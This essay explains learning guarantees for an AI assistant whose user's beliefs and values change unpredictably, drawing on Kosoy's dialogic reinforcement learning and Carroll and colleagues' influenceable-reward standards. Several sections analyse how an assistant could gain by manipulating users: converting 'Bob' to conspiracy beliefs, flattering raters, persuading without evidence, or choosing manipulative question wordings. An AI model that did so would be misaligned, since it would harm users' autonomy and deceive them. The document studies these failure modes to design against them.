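# Learning guarantees for serving a user whose beliefs change in ways that cannot be modelled

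## The user who changes their mind, and what a guarantee would promise

A learning guarantee is a theorem that bounds how much a learner can lose while it is still learning. Here the learner is an assistant, a program that chooses actions on behalf of a person, the user. Most theorems of this kind assume that what the assistant has to learn either stays fixed or changes by a rule that the assistant could in principle discover. People's opinions often change without following such a rule. The question of what a designer can still prove in that case belongs to reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards), decision theory, and agent foundations (the branch of AI safety research that looks for mathematical descriptions of agents and their goals).

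### A belief as a daily payoff

In a simple example, an assistant books an event for its user each morning, to be held outdoors or indoors that day. The outdoor event is worth 1 to the user if the weather is dry and 0 if it is wet. The indoor event is worth 0.5 either way. The user's credence in dry weather (the probability they give it) is 0.7 on Monday, 0.3 on Tuesday and 0.6 on Wednesday. Neither a forecast nor a look at the sky explains these changes.

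Judged by the user's own beliefs, an outdoor booking has an expected value of credence × 1 + (1 − credence) × 0, which equals the credence. Suppose the assistant asks for the user's belief on Monday morning, but after that learns each day's belief only in the evening, so it books each later day using the previous day's belief.

| Way of booking | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
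| Always outdoors | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Always indoors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| By today's belief | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| By yesterday's belief | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

On Tuesday the assistant books outdoors because Monday's credence was 0.7, and it loses 0.2, judged by Tuesday's credence. On Wednesday it books indoors because Tuesday's credence was 0.3, and it loses another 0.1, judged by Wednesday's. Using the previous day's credence causes a loss only when the credence has since crossed 0.5, and the loss is the distance from 0.5 to the new credence.

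To the assistant, one action has a payoff that drifts and the other has a fixed payoff. The payoffs could be the same if the user's beliefs were steady and the climate changed erratically instead. A theorem about drifting payoffs therefore also applies to drifting beliefs, provided the assistant has some way to observe the belief. Observing the weather is not enough, because a dry Tuesday gives a payoff of 1 but no information about the user's belief of 0.3.

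Regret is the reward of a chosen comparator minus the reward the assistant obtained, so it means little unless the comparator is named. Over the three days, the assistant's regret is 0.3 against a comparator that books by today's belief, 0.1 against one that always books outdoors, and zero against one that always books indoors.

### What the assistant can suppose about the user

A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing the evidence, such as the user's 0.7 on Monday. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a prior, multiplies the odds of dry weather by the probability of the evidence if the day is dry, divided by its probability if the day is wet. To lower the user's credence from 0.7 to 0.3, a forecast would have to be about 5.4 times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. To raise it from there to 0.6, a forecast would have to be 3.5 times as likely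 before a dry day as before a wet one. Without evidence, the rule leaves the credence unchanged.

The assistant can also have a prior over hypotheses about the user. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses: the user's credence is always 0.7, or it is always 0.3. Monday's answer rules out one, Tuesday's rules out the other, and the assistant has nothing left to update. This setup violates realizability, the assumption that the true process, which here includes the user's changes of mind, is one of the learner's hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in agent foundations, contrasts the realizable setting with the "agnostic" one, where the learner does not make this assumption and can aim only for its best available approximation. When she drew the contrast, she knew of no agnostic result for reinforcement learning.

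A method described in RL Theory's *Introduction*, a set of lecture notes, shows why proofs rely on the assumption that the learner's starting set of plausible models includes the true one. The learner removes models that the data make unlikely and acts on whichever remaining model predicts the highest reward. The argument works because, with high probability, the true model always remains in the set. If it was not there at the start, the remaining models may all be wrong.

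The failure is usually less abrupt than in the two-hypothesis case, and the learner keeps being wrong. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to Kosoy's approach, gives an example in which a learner assumes that coin flips are independent with a fixed bias, and that every bias is equally likely to begin with. The learner's probability for heads is then (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). If the coin always alternates between heads and tails, this probability settles at one half, which misses the pattern but is a tolerable summary. If the flips come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on), the probability never settles. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that will not occur in the next run.

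Suppose heads stands for a day on which the user is certain of dry weather, and tails for a day on which they are certain of rain. An assistant that follows this prediction books the wrong event for roughly the first third of every long run, and loses 0.5 points each time. Its average loss at the end of any long run is about a sixth of a point per day, and this does not shrink over time. Yet this user is not hard to serve, because they change their mind fewer than twenty times in a million days. An assistant that booked by yesterday's belief would lose less than 10 points in all that time. The prediction did badly because none of the hypotheses on its list allowed the user to change.

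A longer list of hypotheses may still not include the real user. The same introduction argues that exact models are out of reach in general, because a learner cannot specify a hypothesis of greater computational complexity than its own. Two agents that model each other cannot both do so perfectly, and this applies to an assistant and a user who forms opinions about it. One reader objected that learning does not always require simulation. For example, a learner that knows it faces one of two functions on graphs may be able to tell which with a single well-chosen question, even if both are very hard to compute. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that it is very implausible that a class of hypotheses which people can write down and a learner can learn also contains an exact description of the real universe. The objection partly applies to the assistant, which may only need to tell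 a few candidate users apart rather than simulate its user, but the true user must still be among the candidates.

Kosoy writes that, with enough computing power, a human mind becomes realizable for a learning algorithm while the world at large remains far from realizable, though emulating a brain outright is still "computationally formidable". An assistant with very large computing resources might therefore be able to model its user. This is little help to anyone designing an assistant now, and a user's opinions also respond to a world that nobody has modelled.

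Sometimes the assistant has no good grounds for assigning probabilities to hypotheses. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Suppose the assistant knows only that the user's credence in dry weather lies between 0.3 and 0.7. It can then work with a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, which here contains every distribution that gives dry weather a probability in that range. The set is closed because it includes its end points, and convex because it includes every mixture of its members, such as 0.5, which is a mixture of 0.3 and 0.7. An outdoor booking is then worth anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and the assistant has no basis for calling one figure in that range more likely than another.

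### The form of the promise

Under a standard guarantee in this field, for every process in a stated class, the assistant's regret after T rounds, measured against a stated comparator, stays below a stated function of T. The designer has to choose the class, the comparator and the function, and a stronger choice for one usually requires a weaker choice for another.

The booking example gives a small guarantee. When the credence crosses 0.5, the distance from 0.5 to its new value is never more than the distance it moved that day, so the loss from using yesterday's belief is at most the size of that day's move. Summing over days, for every sequence of credences whose moves total at most V, the assistant that books by yesterday's belief has regret of at most V against the comparator that books by today's. (In the example the moves total 0.7 and the regret is 0.3.) The proof requires the user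 to report honestly every evening, but it requires no prior and no theory of why the user's belief moves. The guarantee weakens as V grows.

The average loss per round is at most the bound divided by T, so it shrinks towards zero if the bound grows more slowly than T. For instance, if the user's moves total no more than the square root of T, the average loss after 10,000 days is at most 100/10,000, or 0.01 a day. But if a user swings between 0.7 and 0.3 every day, moving by 0.4 each time, the assistant loses 0.2 a day for ever. A learner that noticed the alternation could avoid this loss, but no learner could do so if the swings followed no pattern.

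Kosoy proved a bound of this shape for an assistant that can hand a decision over to a human advisor, where only the advisor sees the rewards. Regret over n rounds grows at most in proportion to n to the power 2/3, so average regret per round is at most proportional to 1 over the cube root of n. With a constant of 1, that allows an average loss of 0.1 after a thousand rounds and 0.01 after a million. With a constant of 10, the bound after a thousand days would be 1, which is uninformative because the booking assistant can lose at most 0.5 a day. The theorem also assumes that the optimal action is the one the advisor is most likely to choose, which Kosoy herself describes as a rather strong assumption. For a user at 0.7 on Monday and 0.3 on Tuesday, it is not clear which booking would count as optimal.

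Even if the average loss shrinks to zero, the total loss can also grow without limit, and the result on any particular day can be very bad. That may be acceptable for weekly picnics but not for a wedding. If one action can do permanent damage (a "trap" in reinforcement learning), there may be no later rounds in which to make up for it.

### Three things that can change

On Monday a user wants to book an outdoor event, and on Tuesday they want an indoor one. The assistant sees that the user's preference between the two bookings has changed, but the change could have at least three different causes.

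The user may have changed their mind because of new evidence. For example, they might have read a forecast and lowered their probability from 0.7 to 0.3, as Bayes' rule prescribes, and would do the same again given the same forecast. An assistant that saw the forecast and knew how much the user trusted it could have predicted the change.

The user may instead have changed how they handle evidence. They may trust a forecaster this week whom they dismissed last week, or become more pessimistic about the weather for no reason they could give. The assistant then cannot work out what they now believe from a record of everything they have read.

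Or the user's values may have changed. Their credence in a dry day is still 0.7, but indoor events are now worth 0.8 to them instead of 0.5, so the indoor booking is better. They make the same choice on Tuesday as they would if their credence had fallen to 0.3. But a convincing forecast of sunshine would persuade a user whose credence had fallen to book outdoors again, while a user whose values had changed would do so only if their credence rose above 0.8.

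Kosoy arrived at the problem of users with unstable beliefs through a scheme she named dialogic reinforcement learning. In this scheme, the assistant learns what the user knows and values by asking questions in a formal language, with explanations in ordinary words. Her criterion of success was that the assistant should come to do as well as possible according to the user's own state of knowledge. This assumes that the user's state of knowledge stays fixed or changes by a known rule. Kosoy called a user "fickle" if their beliefs change by no discernible rule, and not necessarily by Bayesian updating. A fickle user has no single prior by which to score the assistant, so the criterion must be revised before it can be used to judge an algorithm.

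An assistant cannot prove from the credences alone that its user is fickle. A perfect Bayesian would have the same three credences after receiving private evidence of 5.4 to 1 for rain on Tuesday and 3.5 to 1 for sunshine on Wednesday. So if a guarantee held only for fickle users, or only for Bayesian ones, the assistant could not tell whether it applied.

### The order of work

*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes her method as "desiderata-first", which means stating precise criteria that would make an algorithm safe and then looking for algorithms that provably meet them. The more popular approach is to start from a promising algorithm and try to make it safe. A fickle user gives a practical reason to put the criterion first, since the same three bookings gave a regret of 0.3, 0.1 or zero depending on the comparator.

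The designer first fixes the standard, including whose beliefs count and as of which day. The standard refers to credences that only the user has, so the assistant must learn them, presumably by asking. The designer then assumes something about how the user's beliefs change, for example that the changes are small in total, follow one of a list of patterns, or stay within a range. Allowing a wider class of changes covers more users but supports a weaker guarantee.

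The last task is to limit the harm if that assumption is false, because the inequality guarantees nothing for a user outside the class. Kosoy's proposed minimum for this case, the "Hippocratic principle", is that the assistant should not, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, make things worse than if the user handled them alone.

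## Choosing whose beliefs the assistant is judged by

Kosoy's dialogic scheme compares the assistant with the policy that is best according to the user's own knowledge. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the assistant might meet. When the user's beliefs change over time, the designer also has to decide which of those beliefs to use in the comparison. That decision affects both what the assistant should do and whether it gains by changing the user's mind.

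### Regret by the user's own knowledge

Let P stand for the user's beliefs about the world and about their own values. Let E_P[U(π)] be the utility that P leads the user to expect if the assistant follows policy π. Then

subjective regret = (the highest E_P[U(π)] of any policy π) − E_P[U(the assistant's policy)]

Kosoy's subjective regret bound requires the assistant to approach the highest figure as its planning horizon lengthens.

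This standard lets the assistant do more than the user could have done alone. P includes what the user would conclude from new evidence, so the best policy under P uses everything the assistant observes. P can also include beliefs about calculations that the user cannot perform. For example, a user who cannot work out the cheapest route through forty towns may still be sure that a correct calculation would find it. Judged by that user's beliefs, the best policy is to run the calculation and follow the result.

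The formula uses a single P, but a fickle user has different ones at different times. Suppose the user must choose between two projects. Project A is worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it is not, while project B is worth 0.5 for certain. The user's credence that A is good is 0.7 today and will be 0.2 tomorrow, with no relevant evidence arriving in between. A is the better choice under today's P, but B is better under tomorrow's. No single Bayesian prior can produce both credences without new evidence. Averaging them gives 0.45, which is not the user's credence on either day.

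### A separate player for each history

Kosoy's solution extends an older idea from economics about people whose preferences are dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the plan they make today for tomorrow is not the one they will want tomorrow. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, attribute two responses to the economist Robert Strotz. A person who foresees the conflict can commit at the outset to the plan that looks best then, or look for the best plan that their later selves will carry out. The second response amounts to a game between the same person at different times. The solution to this game is a subgame perfect equilibrium, a plan under which no self, at any point the game could reach, would do better by changing only its own action.

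Kosoy applies the game to inconsistent beliefs. A history is the list of everything the assistant has done and observed so far. Kosoy treats each possible history as a separate player that chooses only the assistant's next action, and the players' choices together make up a policy. A player's payoff is the policy's expected utility, computed with the user's beliefs and reward function at that history. The players are just a way to set up the problem, since the assistant takes every action.

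For a history h, let Q_h(a) be the value of taking action a and following the equilibrium afterwards, judged by the user's beliefs and reward function at h. The Bellman error at h is the value lost there by taking an action worse than the best one available:

Bellman error at h = (the highest Q_h(a) of any action a) − Q_h(the action taken)

The assistant's regret is the sum of these errors over the histories that actually occur. An assistant that follows the equilibrium has zero regret. Kosoy calls a bound on this sum "dynamically subjective" because the beliefs used to score the assistant change whenever the user's beliefs change.

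### Two days and two projects

The assistant can commit to project A or B today, or wait until tomorrow for a penalty of 0.05. If it waits, it will choose based on the user's belief tomorrow. Committing to A today is worth 0.70 based on the user's belief today. The value of waiting depends on whether and how the user expects their belief to change overnight.

Suppose first that the user expects to know the truth tomorrow. With probability 0.7 they will learn that A is good and get 1, and with probability 0.3 they will learn that it is not and take B for 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.80. The assistant should wait, and committing to A today has a Bellman error of 0.10.

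Now suppose the user expects tomorrow's belief to be 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance, whether or not A is good. The assistant will then be equally likely to choose A, which today's user values at 0.7, or B, which today's user values at 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.55. Committing to A today is worth 0.70, so it is the best action, and waiting has a Bellman error of 0.15.

Between these extremes, let q be the probability that tomorrow's choice will be right (A if A is good, B if it is not), and suppose q is the same in both cases. Waiting is worth 0.30 + 0.5q, which exceeds 0.70 only if q is above 0.8. A user who expects to learn the truth with probability 0.6, and to choose at random otherwise, is exactly at that threshold. In equilibrium, decisions are therefore left to the future user only as far as the present user trusts the future one. In deciding how much to trust,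 the present user can take into account fatigue, bad company, or the chance that someone will have tampered with the user's answers by tomorrow.

The user's forecast of their own mind may be wrong, and this standard does not correct it. If a user changes their mind at random but is convinced that they will learn the truth tomorrow, waiting is still worth 0.80 by their belief. An assistant that has watched them change their mind for months may know that this forecast is wrong, but if it therefore commits to A today, it has a regret of 0.10.

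### When this is ordinary regret, and what the ur-prior does

Kosoy notes that the new definition gives the same result as subjective regret when the user updates by Bayes' rule on what the assistant observes. In the example where the user will learn the truth, suppose the assistant waits and then chooses B regardless. Waiting is right, so the error on the first day is zero. On the second day, there is a 0.7 probability that the user finds A is good, in which case choosing B loses 0.5, so the expected total error is 0.35. Subjective regret compares the whole policy with the best one, which is worth 0.80. This policy is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, so the difference is again 0.35. The two calculations agree because the user's beliefs tomorrow are today's beliefs updated on the evidence.

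If the second day's belief is a whim, they disagree. The same assistant makes an error of 0.15 by waiting. On the second day, the user has a credence of 0.8 half the time, and choosing B then loses 0.3. This adds 0.15 on average, for a total of 0.30. Judged by the first day's beliefs, the assistant's policy falls short of the best one by 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. The extra 0.05 arises because the second day's user values the rejected project at 0.8 instead of the first day's 0.7. The total therefore adds losses measured by different beliefs, which assumes that those losses are comparable.

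The two definitions also agree for a user who never updates at all, since that user has the same beliefs at every history.

The sum of errors applies to one "reality", a complete account of the world that includes what the user believes and values at each history. To get a single figure for an algorithm, we have to average over realities, weighted by what Kosoy calls the "ur-prior", the prior with which the assistant starts. For a Bayesian user, this average still matches subjective regret if the ur-prior treats the user as calibrated, meaning that things they give a 70% chance turn out true 70% of the time. Kosoy does not require this in general. Suppose the ur-prior gives A only a 0.2 chance of being good when the user's credence is 0.7. The assistant that waits and then always chooses B now has an average regret of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 instead of 0.35. The ur-prior therefore determines how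 much each kind of mistake counts, even though the scoring at each step uses only the user's beliefs.

### Planning around one's later selves

A simpler approach would be to work out each day the plan that is best by that day's beliefs and take its first step. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give an example of how this can fail. Their agent can stop at any step t and collect a reward of t/(t + 1), so 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. It cares only about the current reward and the next one. At every step, waiting once more and then stopping looks better than stopping now, so the agent always waits and never collects a reward.

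An agent that foresees this can reason backwards from what its later selves will do. In another of their examples, an agent can either take an immediate reward that it values at 8 or begin a plan that it values at 9. Its next self weights the rewards differently and would divert the plan to an outcome that the first self values at only 5, so the first self should take the immediate reward.

They prove that an equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many actions and observations, rewards are bounded, and the distant future matters little enough. The selves in their game weight rewards differently over time but agree about the facts, whereas Kosoy's players may disagree about both. Even with this disagreement, an equilibrium still exists when there is a last day and finitely many histories, because the designer can find the best action at each final history using the beliefs held there,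 and then work back one day at a time.

Their result on small inconsistencies resembles the guarantee for the booking assistant. The first self's loss from all later changes of plan is at most roughly the total amount by which the weights change from one self to the next, plus the distance between the first and last sets of weights. Slight inconsistency can therefore do little harm, though they also construct cases in which the loss comes close to this limit.

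Finding the equilibrium is harder when the assistant does not know how the user will change. Lattimore and Hutter require the agent to know exactly how its preferences will change at every future step. Lesmana and Pun give a learning algorithm that works backwards from the last step, improves the policy at each pass and stops at an equilibrium. The algorithm can learn about the environment, but they assume the agent knows the source of its inconsistency from the start, and an assistant serving a fickle user does not know this. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on learning such equilibria in continuous time as still very limited.

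### Discovering a value or acquiring one

"Project A is good" might be a fact about the user's own tastes. In Kosoy's game, the user can be uncertain about their current reward function, and each player has a separate one. The game therefore formally distinguishes two kinds of change in a user's stated values. A change is legitimate if the user learns more about what they valued all along, and illegitimate if the reward function itself changes. The equilibrium policy has a reason to encourage the first kind and avoid the second, because today's player scores the future by today's reward function, and a successor who knows that function better will serve it better.

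The difference can change what the assistant should do even when the user's reports don't reveal it. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the user will report tomorrow that they like A, and a 0.3 probability that they will report that they don't. If the report reveals today's taste, waiting is worth 0.80 as before. If tomorrow's taste is unrelated to today's, the assistant will still choose A 70% of the time, but today's user values that choice at only 0.7, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.59. Committing today is worth 0.70, so the assistant should wait in the first case but not the second, although the reports have the same probabilities in both. Which case applies has to be settled by the user's own opinion about whether tomorrow's self will be wiser or merely different, and many people would have no such opinion.

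Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for the difference in data. Their participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, most often on comparisons with many considerations on both sides. The patient descriptions stayed the same, so new facts about the patients cannot explain the changes.

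Part of this was probably noise, such as lapses of attention. But the researchers fitted a model to each session, and the models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Noise that was equally likely in every session would not produce that pattern. Some participants came to rely on fewer considerations, while others varied unpredictably. A person who drops a consideration might have thought the matter through or might be tired of the survey. Keswani and colleagues conclude that methods based on choices alone are poorly suited to finding out how and why people change their moral preferences.

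Kosoy's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate changes is also disputed. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that people's values change and that some of these changes are legitimate, so an AI system should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, a change is legitimate if the person directed the process and could have stopped it. Someone who decides to spend a year learning to love chess passes this test, but someone drilled into it by a cult does not. Under Kosoy's definition, by contrast, the year of chess is legitimate only if the love of chess was already an undiscovered part of the person's reward function. Otherwise the assistant has a reason to discourage the lessons, unless the user's present values already favour becoming someone who loves chess.

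A designer can describe almost any change of taste as a discovery by making the original reward function rich enough. This includes the cult member's change as well as the chess player's. I therefore think the distinction is a sound part of the definition but still needs a separate account of which descriptions are admissible, which the mathematics does not provide.

### Earliest, current, final or true beliefs

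Kosoy's standard is one of several that a designer could choose. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) makes the general point that once preferences are inconsistent over time, it is ambiguous what it means for one policy to be better than another. The two projects show how far the standards can diverge. Suppose the user expects tomorrow's belief to be a whim, the belief does fall to 0.2, and project A is actually good.

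| What the assistant does | Value by the first day's belief | Value by the last day's belief | Value in the true environment | Sum of Bellman errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to A today | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Commits to B today | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Waits, then chooses A | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Waits, then chooses B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Every standard favours A today except the last day's belief, which favours B. The standards also differ in whether they reward persuasion. Suppose the assistant could use the day of waiting to convince the user, without any evidence, that A is certainly good. By the last day's belief, this would be worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, more than anything the assistant could achieve honestly. By the first day's belief, it would be worth 0.65, which is 0.05 less than committing today. It would also incur a Bellman error of 0.05 in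 Kosoy's game, provided today's user recognises that the persuasion would carry no information.

Using the earliest beliefs throughout removes the reward for persuasion in this example, but it also ignores the user if they reconsider. In Kosoy's game, the beliefs held on each day govern that day's action. Lesmana and Pun argue that an agent acting for someone should keep its plan open to later re-evaluation, which is a reason to prefer the equilibrium to a commitment made on the first day.

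Judging the assistant by the true environment would let it correct a mistaken user. But the comparator is then chosen with knowledge of whether A is good, so the assistant has regret just because it hasn't learned this yet. An assistant with a wrong model of the world could also confidently override the user, whose beliefs would no longer act as a check. If "good" depends on the user's values, the designer still has to say which day's values are the true ones.

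### Eight standards for a user who can be influenced

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare a longer list of standards. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the user's cognitive state (preferences, beliefs and emotions) to the usual elements of reinforcement learning, which are states of the world, actions, and probabilities of moving from one state to another. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the assistant's actions can affect both the world and the user's next cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues call a process "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every reward function the user might come to have.

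In the main example, an assistant can show a user named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates doing nothing at 10 and the conspiracy material at −100. The material turns him into a believer, who rates more of it at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the assistant does nothing, he returns to his natural state. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at that step, three steps of conspiracy material total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while three steps of doing nothing total 30. So an assistant that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. The underlying general result covers users with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change. If the user's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

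| Standard | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each step | Converts Bob, given three steps |
| Final reward | The user at the end, for every step | Converts Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The user at the start, for every step | Locks in the first evaluation and can make the later user miserable |
| Natural shifts | The user as they would have been without the assistant | Gives up on helping the user improve beyond that, and can still reward influence |
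| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step, but the assistant may not alter how the user changes | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user now, with no regard for later steps | Rewards clickbait, and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designer selects | Someone has to select it, and serving it can change the user into someone who rejects it |
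| ParetoUD | Every reward function the user might come to have | Often permits only inaction |

The initial-reward standard can serve a user badly, even though the assistant gains nothing from changing an evaluation that never counts. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the case, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate it if he became one. An assistant that serves his initial wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, where each step is worth −10 by his new evaluation.

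ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is their own proposal. It admits only policies that are at least as good as inaction under every reward function the user might come to have, so no version of the user can complain that the assistant made things worse. Among these, it selects policies that cannot be improved under one reward function without a loss under another. But natural Bob objects to any conspiracy material and converted Bob objects to its absence, so the only policy it admits is to do nothing.

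These examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often it does in practice. Carroll and colleagues liken engagement-driven recommenders to the real-time standard. They liken the usual training of chatbots on human ratings to the final-reward standard, because the rater judges an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters the rater may then score better than a useful one.

Their most general argument concerns Diana, who is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue even when she is tired. Her case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the assistant to convert Bob, and no rule based only on the mathematical structure can give both results. Carroll and colleagues partly accept the objection that the model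 leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, but reply that a designer is unlikely to be able to put everything morally relevant into a model.

Kosoy's game could separate the cases because it includes what the user believes about their later self. If tired Diana thinks she will understand her own interests better after exercise, nudging her can be an equilibrium action. Natural Bob presumably has no such belief about conspiracy theories. Without such beliefs, the game treats the two the same way. With the numbers above, the equilibrium assistant leaves natural Bob alone and doesn't nudge tired Diana to exercise. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the assistant arrives, it gives him conspiracy material indefinitely. In Derek's case, the equilibrium does better than the initial-reward standard, because once he hates poetry, his new evaluation determines whether the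 assistant keeps encouraging him.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations, and that an assistant cannot avoid influencing people. They want designers to govern that influence. Their model treats the user's beliefs and preferences as separate variables, and separates what the assistant does from how designers let it present information. The assistant maximises an estimate of the user's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change the user. One restricts conflict between the user's short-term wants and longer-term values, and another restricts how far the user would reject what happened when looking back at the end.

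Separating beliefs from preferences fits Kosoy's distinction better than a single cognitive state does. But the backward look uses the final user's preferences, so a thoroughly converted Bob would approve. Protection against manipulation therefore has to come from the other limits. The designer must also decide how to measure each kind of change and how much of it to allow. Kanwal and Tran offer their model as a sketch for further work and do not give a learning guarantee. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a whole population with changing norms, so it does not settle which standard to use for one fickle user.

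### Several equilibria, an unchosen prior and an unmodelled user

Kosoy defines regret using "the" equilibrium value, but a game can have more than one equilibrium. For example, the game played by Lattimore and Hutter's agent that always waits has exactly two equilibria, one with stopping at odd-numbered steps and one with stopping at even-numbered steps. If the second self will stop, the first should wait and let it collect 2/3. If the second self will wait, the first should stop and take 1/2. So waiting at the first step has a Bellman error of zero under the even-step equilibrium and 1/2 under the odd-step equilibrium.

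If the last day is fixed, there is only one equilibrium here, but which one depends on whether that day is odd or even, so moving the deadline by a day reverses the right first action. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could pick the equilibrium it prefers, and they regard the problem as another reason to give an agent consistent preferences. The designer of an assistant cannot make the user's preferences consistent. A complete guarantee would have to be stated for a particular equilibrium or hold for all of them.

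Someone must also choose the ur-prior. The user is the natural candidate, but this user has no stable prior and could give one ur-prior on Monday and another on Tuesday. If the designer chooses, the designer's opinions about the world and the user affect the average, as they did when a 0.2 chance for project A cut the regret from 0.35 to 0.10. A bound that held in every reality separately would avoid the choice, but it would be harder to prove and probably weaker.

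Kosoy's own objection is more serious than either of these. The bound assumes realizability, so it guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complex for the assistant to model. The assistant may still learn some regularities in the user's beliefs, but these may not be enough. Kosoy worries about an assistant powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not powerful enough to know that the user would not want it. She therefore adds a second criterion, which limits the harm when the user does not fit the model and must hold together with the regret bound.

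## Finding out what the user believes by asking

Every score in Kosoy's game depends on what the user believes and values, so the assistant needs to find this out. In dialogic reinforcement learning, it does so by asking the user. Kosoy presented the scheme in August 2020 at one of the online meetings listed in *AI Safety Discussion Days*. In her abstract, she calls it a "draft proposal" for a complete solution to the alignment problem.

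### From a formal question to an answer

The assistant has a mathematical model of the world that covers what the assistant can observe and do, what the user values, and what Kosoy calls corruption, meaning any process that manipulates the user or spoils the information they give. The assistant can express statements about this model in a formal language and ask the user for the probability of a statement or the expected value of some quantity. The model also includes the user and the questioning, so the assistant can ask how the user expects to respond to something later.

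Few users could read such a question. Even "Will it be dry?" would become a long expression about rain gauges, places and hours. The exchange therefore has four steps:

1. The assistant chooses a question in the formal language.
2. It adds an annotation, which explains the question in ordinary words and has to convince the user that the explanation is accurate.
3. The user accepts, rejects or grades the annotation.
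4. If the annotation is acceptable and the user has an answer, they give it.

The third step is the weak point, because the user has to judge a translation from a language they mostly cannot read. Kosoy wants the user and the assistant to build a shared vocabulary by settling simple terms first and using them to define harder ones. They can also define a term by examples, as long as the assistant generalises from them using a restricted family of rules. To guard against deceptive annotations, the assistant writes the best case it can against its own annotation.

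The user can also ask questions. The assistant translates each question into the formal language, argues for and against the translation, and answers once the user accepts the translation. A detailed answer about a possible future could expose the user to something corrupting, so Kosoy would either keep answers short or have the assistant withhold dangerous parts and tell the user it has done so.

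### Missing, changed and contradictory answers

Kosoy wants to assume little about the user's competence. Since some users will be unable to answer certain questions, the designer can either assume that the questions they can answer are enough or choose a weaker comparator, which is given every answer the user could give but not the full beliefs behind those answers. Suppose a user cannot give a probability of dry weather but can say which booking they prefer. The weaker comparator is given only that preference, which is enough to choose the booking.

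If two answers contradict each other, the assistant explains the conflict and asks the user to resolve it. For example, if the user gives dry weather a probability of 0.7 and wet weather 0.5, the assistant points out that the two should add up to 1. If the user instead changes an earlier answer, the assistant uses the new one. The assistant may also predict an answer rather than asking, but this assumes some regularity in the user's beliefs.

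Before an irreversible step, the assistant asks for a committed answer. Suppose the user said on Monday that they wanted an indoor wedding venue and on Wednesday that they wanted an outdoor one, and the deposit is due at noon on Friday. The assistant waits until Friday morning, explains what the user would gain and give up with each venue, and pays the deposit on the one they choose. Waiting gives the user time to think, but the assistant must ask sooner if delay would be dangerous. If the user changes their mind again on Saturday, the deposit is gone, and the assistant can promise only to make the best of the situation from there.

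The committed answer may still be Friday's whim. Kosoy later concluded that her game makes a separate commitment rule unnecessary, because it already determines when the assistant should wait. A fixed rule of asking as late as possible would do worse. In the two-project example, it would lose 0.15 with the user who expected tomorrow's belief to be a whim, because the assistant would wait anyway.

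### Questions that manipulate

An assistant that always asks the question with the highest estimated value must search many possible wordings, some of which change the user's beliefs instead of revealing them. For example, "Given how often outdoor weddings end in disaster, how likely is rain?" might produce a confident, predictable answer, and an assistant that values such answers would favour this wording. The more wordings it searches, the more likely it is to find one whose estimated value is badly wrong.

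Kosoy's main defence is quantilization, a method proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal does not include avoiding a crash. A quantilizer samples from the better part of a trusted distribution instead of taking the best option it can find. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines it exactly as an agent that ranks the options by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q of the trusted distribution, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the trusted probabilities. The trusted distribution might consist of questions that careful human interviewers ask.

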